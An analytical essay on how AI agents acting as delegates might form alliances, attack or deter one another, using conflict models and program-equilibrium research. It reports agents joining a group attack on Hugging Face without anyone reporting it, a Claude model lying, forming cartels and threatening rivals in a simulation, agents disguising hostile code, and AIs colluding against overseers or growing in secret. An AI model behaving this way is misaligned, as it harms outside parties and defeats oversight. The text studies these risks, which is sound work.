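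This was not chain-ganging, because no agent's survival depended on the others' success. If the attack on Hugging Face had failed, the agents that stayed out would have been no less safe. A chain-ganged state acts to save itself, but METR found agents that risked their own tasks for the good of the group.

The difference affects what would prevent a wider war. Strong defences make chain-ganging less likely, but they would not stop a delegate that joins because its peers have joined. They might even encourage it by making the fight less risky. Restraining that delegate would require changing what it sees others doing or how much weight it gives to their example.

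More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active in the group for some hours before the attack quickly joined the attack. This figure is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary agent would follow its peers. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the group unless they were already misbehaving to some degree, so the example of others may have helped them justify what they were already inclined to do. This selection may also explain why Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent tried to stop or report the attack. A coalition against an aggressor needs members who disagree with the aggressor, and this group had probably attracted few of them.

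According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that teaching agents to work under the direction of other agents was an important reason why they deferred to one another. Training agents to resist others can also cause problems. After Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated competition between vending-machine operators. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. A developer that wanted delegates to stay out of their allies' wars without starting their own would have to avoid making them either too deferential or too aggressive.

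### What neither case contained

The agents in the language experiment had different assignments, but one research team gave them all, and no person's safety or property depended on the result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to one company's tests. Neither case therefore shows what an agent does when helping an ally would endanger its own principal. The agents in Anthropic's earlier marketplace had separate principals, but they could only trade.

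None of the agents had promised in advance to defend another. They agreed to truces after the fighting had started, and in the attack on Hugging Face they joined a project already under way. Without such a promise, researchers cannot observe whether it deters an attacker, emboldens the ally that receives it, or draws in an agent that would otherwise have stayed out.

Neither case had rival blocs. In one, three agents each fought alone, and in the other, a single large group attacked an outside target. No agent had to choose between two camps, and no group faced another that could retaliate on behalf of a member.

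## Whether superintelligent delegates would form alliances as states do

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, argue that humanity would probably be safer with many powerful AIs than with one. Suppose each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side and may win concessions for it, as small states sometimes do by joining coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry most about lasting conflict among the AIs, which could kill people who had no part in it. They concede that aiming for a single AI might be safer if such conflict were likely enough.

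The argument works best if the AIs are independent. If each of ten AIs has a separate 10 per cent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65 per cent. If all ten descend from one model and share its values, the chance is only 10 per cent. A friendly minority may also be too weak to matter, because in Niou and Ordeshook's models a majority can eliminate any member whose strength no coalition needs.

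Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider AIs that seek power for their own goals, whereas a delegate might fight because it serves its principal perfectly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge.

### The race between attack and defence

To estimate whether more than one AI would survive, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the Lag-Attack-Defense model. One AI starts developing before another, and each takes the same time, *T*, to become able to plan an attack or a defence. The leader then needs time *A* to attack, and its rival needs time *D* to defend itself. If the rival started later by a lag of *L*, the leader can attack at time *T* + *A*, and the rival's defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. *T* appears on both sides, so it makes no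 difference. The leader prevails if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

| Attack time | Defence time | Lag | Rival's defence ready | Powers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 3 days | Day 8 | Two |
| 10 days | 5 days | 60 days | Day 65 | One |
| 10 days | 12 days | None | Day 12 | One |

The days count from when the leader can start planning. In the last row, the rival starts at the same time as the leader but loses because defence takes longer than attack.

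In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, the chance that one power remains is at least 92 per cent if the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days. It falls to about 0.3 per cent if the lag averages 15 days, attack 30 and defence three. Both percentages follow from the times chosen for the example, so they are not forecasts.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that defence often takes longer, because an attacker needs only one security flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side independently has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, the attacker is practically certain to find a flaw that the defender missed. If each side's chance is 99.9 per cent, the probability of this falls to about 10 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that very thorough searching by both sides could therefore favour defence.

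For delegates, the lag would depend largely on when each person received the newest model. A supplier that gave some customers a model 60 days early would put everyone else in the table's second row. If the supplier released the model to everyone at once, the lag would be zero, and safety would depend on whether defence was faster than attack.

In a fuller version of the model, the AIs choose whether to attack. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has good reason to defend first, because a rival might catch it unprepared while it is planning an attack. This reason is stronger when there are more rivals, since an attacker has more opponents to defeat and every AI has more possible attackers.

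Whether an AI attacks also depends on how bad failure would be. If it values victory at 100, peace at 40 and a failed attack at −20, it will attack when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If the victim's allies would retaliate and lower the value of failure to −200, it needs a chance above 80 per cent. Allies can therefore deter an attack even if they could not save the victim, provided they survive to punish the attacker.

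### Allies that share defences

The simple model has no allies, but they are easy to add. Suppose the leader needs ten days to attack, and two rivals, B and C, lag it by three and seven days. Each rival needs five days to build a defence, so B is ready on day 8 and C on day 12. On its own, C falls because the leader can attack two days before C's defence is ready. If B can copy its defence to C within a day, C is safe by day 9.

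Software is easy to copy, so an ally that has already protected itself has less reason to pass the buck than one that must send an army. But someone still has to develop the defence, and a flaw in it would expose every system that uses it.

Sharing shortens the defence time without removing the lag. If C started 60 days late, it could not run B's defence by day 10, although B might still be able to protect C's computers itself. Attackers can also share work. If an ally helped the leader halve its attack time to five days, both B and C would fall.

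### Coalitions against a growing leader

An AI that cannot win at once might still win by growing faster than its rivals. Balance-of-power theory suggests that the rivals would foresee this and combine while they were still stronger together. The time they have to do so depends on their number and on the difference in growth rates. Suppose the leader starts twice as strong as each rival and doubles in strength every month, while the rivals double every two months. The leader matches five rivals combined after about 2.6 months, 20 rivals after 6.6 months, and eight billion after a little over five years. Going from 20 rivals to eight billion therefore adds less than five years. If the leader doubled every day and the rivals every two days, eight billion rivals would have about two months.

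A large coalition could use that time well only if its members agreed to act. Each might wait for the others to move first, and the leader could offer some of them a share of its gains in return for staying out. The argument for balancing is strongest when a few AIs of similar strength can all see who is ahead, and weaker when the leader can hide its growth.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd doubts that peace would survive once many people controlled such systems, mainly because an AI could grow in secret. Herd assumes that AIs reliably follow orders, so the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. Someone could tell an AI to hide, build factories that reproduce themselves, use them to improve its own intelligence, and develop weapons until it had one that would work. Better network security would not stop an AI building underground or away from Earth. Herd compares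 this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players and only one round, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

If each controller had a one-in-1,000 chance of ordering such an attack in a given year, the chance that at least one of nine controllers would order one that year would be less than 1 per cent. Eight billion controllers would order about eight million attacks a year, so a society of delegates would have to survive many attempts.

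Herd considers several replies. States have survived with nuclear weapons, but only nine have had them. A coalition of AIs could watch everyone for signs of a hidden build-up, though this might end privacy. A few governments with such AIs might keep the peace for a time, and Herd hopes that the first to have them will halt further development and share the benefits widely. This would prevent everyone from having an independent superintelligent delegate.

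The best reply to Herd is that a secret attacker must outgrow everyone else using only the energy and materials it can obtain unnoticed. If defenders usually discover attackers early and can contain them, millions of attempts could fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for many AIs depends on much the same condition, because there will not be many AIs for long if one attack is enough to defeat the rest.

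### How delegates differ from states

Delegates differ from states in ways that change how much they need allies, how much allies can help one another and how much they lose by fighting. Some of these differences make chain-ganging or buck-passing more likely, and others make them less likely.

| Difference from states | Chain-ganging | Buck-passing |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of actors | Less likely, because few allies are vital | More likely, because others could help instead |
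| Much faster decisions and attacks | More likely, if allies commit in advance to save time | Less likely with automatic help, more likely without it |
| Very unequal computing power | Less likely between a giant and a small client, more likely between allied giants | More likely among small delegates, which can rely on a giant |
| Dependence on a few models or providers | More likely among customers who would all suffer if their provider fell | Less likely if the provider can order them to help |
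| Easy copying | Less likely, if a backup can replace a lost ally | Less likely, if copies can help several victims at once |
| Principals with different interests | Less likely, unless an ally's defeat endangers the delegate's own principal | More likely, because the helper's principal bears the cost |

Copying has the least certain effect. Hammond and colleagues note that developers can spread the vast cost of training a system over millions of copies. A destroyed delegate would therefore be cheap to replace if its principal had a backup and a computer to run it on. The principal can't be restored from a backup, so the loss of an ally could be trivial in a fight over data but irreversible in one that killed people. An attacker might also use captured computers to run more copies of itself.

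Because delegates depend on their providers, a pact between two delegates may really be a pact between two companies. If a company can switch off its customers' delegates or rewrite their instructions, the delegates' promises are only as reliable as the company. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, so a victim might receive help from all of them or from none.

Speed and copying also make relative strength harder to judge. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model to war between humans and AIs. In this model, the two sides fight only if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein expects them to disagree because AI capabilities are hard for people to measure, and to distrust each other because those capabilities can jump suddenly. Both problems could also arise between delegates. A delegate about to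 receive a major upgrade could not easily convince a weaker one that it would keep their agreement afterward, so the weaker delegate might attack before the upgrade.

Goldstein also thinks that humans and AIs would struggle to agree on limits to a war, because states base such limits on things both sides have, such as borders, cities and civilians. Delegates would find this easier because each acts for a person with a body and a home, so a rule against harming principals would protect every side in the same way. Delegates could perhaps keep to that rule even while fighting over computers.

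### When an ally strikes first

Four delegates, A, B, C and D, are equally strong, and C and D have pacts with A. If A strikes B first, what happens next depends on the wording of those pacts.

| C and D's promise to A | When A strikes B | If B strikes back |
|---|---|---|
| Help in any war | C and D join the attack | They keep fighting B |
| Help if anyone attacks A | C and D stay out | They fight B, unless the pact excludes retaliation |
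| Help if anyone attacks A, but void if A strikes first | C and D stay out | They still stay out |

Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, and A gains 100 if it wins and loses 150 if it loses. With an unconditional pact, A's side has three-quarters of the strength, so A expects to gain 37.5 by attacking. If a first strike voids the pact, A fights alone with an even chance of winning and expects to lose 25.

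The middle promise sounds defensive but can protect an aggressor. A could seize some of B's computers and then stop. If B struck back, C and D would have to help A, and B's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, so B might let A keep what it took. Delegates that wanted a purely defensive pact would have to state that the promise does not cover retaliation for an ally's own attack.

B may have allies too. Suppose E and F, each as strong as A, have promised to defend B. If both alliances are unconditional, all six delegates would enter the war. If A's pacts contain a clause that voids them when A strikes first, A fights alone against B, E and F and wins only a quarter of the time. The clause therefore keeps C and D out of the war and helps deter A from starting it.

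The clause doesn't make C less dependent on A, however. If C badly needs A as an ally, it still has reason to fight after the pact lapses, just as Germany went beyond its treaty in 1914 to support Austria-Hungary. With the pact void, B might also destroy A rather than only recover its losses. C and D could prevent this by promising to protect A's principal in all circumstances, but not A's gains from an attack.

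Such a clause also eases Snyder's alliance dilemma, but only if everyone can tell whether A is attacking or defending.

### Proving who began

An attack on a computer system may have no obvious beginning. A might hide a program in B's system in March, B might discover it and shut down some of A's computers in May, and A might then activate the program in June. A pact would have to specify which of these acts counts as the first strike.

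The facts are also hard to establish. A and B control their own records and could alter them. Neutral delegates could keep copies that nobody can change, but these might show only which computer sent an attack, not who controlled it. B could fake an attack from A to make A's allies abandon it, much as agents in Anthropic's experiments disguised their hostile code.

C and D also have a stake in deciding who struck first. If they would rather not fight, blaming A gives them an excuse to pass the buck, but if they want a share of B's computers, they gain by blaming B. Delegates could agree beforehand to accept a neutral group's verdict, although a fast attack might be over before the group reached one.

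Preemption is harder to judge, because A may claim that B was about to attack. A plan of attack in B's files would prove little, since a careful delegate might prepare such plans without meaning to use them. Warnings are also unreliable when real attacks are rare. Suppose A's warning system detects 99 per cent of imminent attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. If a real attack is imminent on one day in 100,000, about 99 alarms in 100 are false. Eight billion delegates with such systems would receive about eight million false alarms a day.

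Excusing preemptive attacks under a pact would therefore mean excusing many against delegates that had planned no attack, though a pact that never excused them would sometimes leave a threatened ally waiting for an attack it could not survive. Allies could reduce the harm from mistakes by counterattacking only once they had evidence. Until then, they could give help that injures nobody, such as restoring access, lending computers or sheltering a principal, but this would be enough only if victims usually survived the first attack.

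### Agents that read each other's code

Delegates might avoid some of these disputes by inspecting one another before they make a pact. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the basic idea, which is to have each player submit a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. If both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and otherwise defects, both cooperate and get 2. A player who switches to a different program meets defection and gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching, and the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

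Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. If all the programs match, each player does its agreed part. If one player submits a different program, the others hold that player to the lowest result they can force on it. Delegates could build a mutual defence pact this way.

An equilibrium only requires that no player could gain by switching programs alone. Tennenholtz's program checks the players in a fixed order and punishes the first one whose program differs from its own. If two players defect together, the rest punish only one of them. A pact against aggression needs to withstand a coalition of defectors.

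Requiring identical programs also makes a pact fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Updating a delegate could likewise end its alliances.

A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program will cooperate if they can search long enough for a proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The theorem then guarantees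 that such a proof exists.

The search can be far too slow for a crisis. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call it computationally impractical, and they worked out what their programs would do by mathematical proof instead of running them. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) accounted for delay by reducing players' payoffs as their programs take longer. If a delegate were under attack, its payoff would fall steeply with delay.

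Programs can also simulate each other. Oesterheld (2018) developed this approach in *Robust program equilibrium* as a less fragile alternative to relying on exact copies. To keep the simulations from continuing forever, each program cooperates a small fraction of the time without simulating the other, which eventually ends the chain. With three players, each simulation usually starts two more, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes as a "hydra of simulations". If each program simulates the others 90 per cent of the time, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 new ones with three players and 8.1 with ten. A shared random signal that stops every simulation at the same depth can prevent endless growth, but all the delegates would have to trust it.

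Real delegates would probably see only part of one another's workings. Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency using eight simple programs in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that was removed by the available information. Programs with a caution level of 0.8 cooperated only if they were at least 80 per cent sure of facing an opponent they would cooperate with. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. A small change in what delegates could see of one another might therefore create or destroy trust across a whole society of them.

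More cautious programs needed more transparency, and those that required certainty needed full transparency. Even then, mutual defection remained an equilibrium, so full transparency makes peace possible but does not ensure that delegates choose it. Duclaux and colleagues were concerned about AIs colluding against their overseers, and the openness that would help delegates keep the peace could also help them collude.

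Language models offer a quicker but less certain way to read code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters that infer what another agent's program will do, without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names gave no clues. If its errors were independent, a delegate with that accuracy would judge ten allies all correctly only 28 per cent of the time. Current models would probably do better, but they could also write programs that are harder to read.

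In a further experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs for repeated two-player games after seeing their opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints with any frequency, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. In simulations of which types would spread through a population, both cooperative and deceptive agents could persist in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but purely self-interested agents displaced both in a game about collecting coins on a grid. Each game had only two players, so no agent could form an alliance against another.

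If delegates could read each other's programs reliably, C could check that A's program would never strike first before making a pact with it, rather than waiting for a war and then working out what A had done. But the programs in these studies are short, whereas a delegate built on a large neural network has no brief set of rules to inspect. C would also need proof that A was running the program it had shown, and that A's principal could not replace that program during a crisis. A delegate that could never strike first would have to rely on its own defences or its allies' retaliation, even when an attack was imminent.
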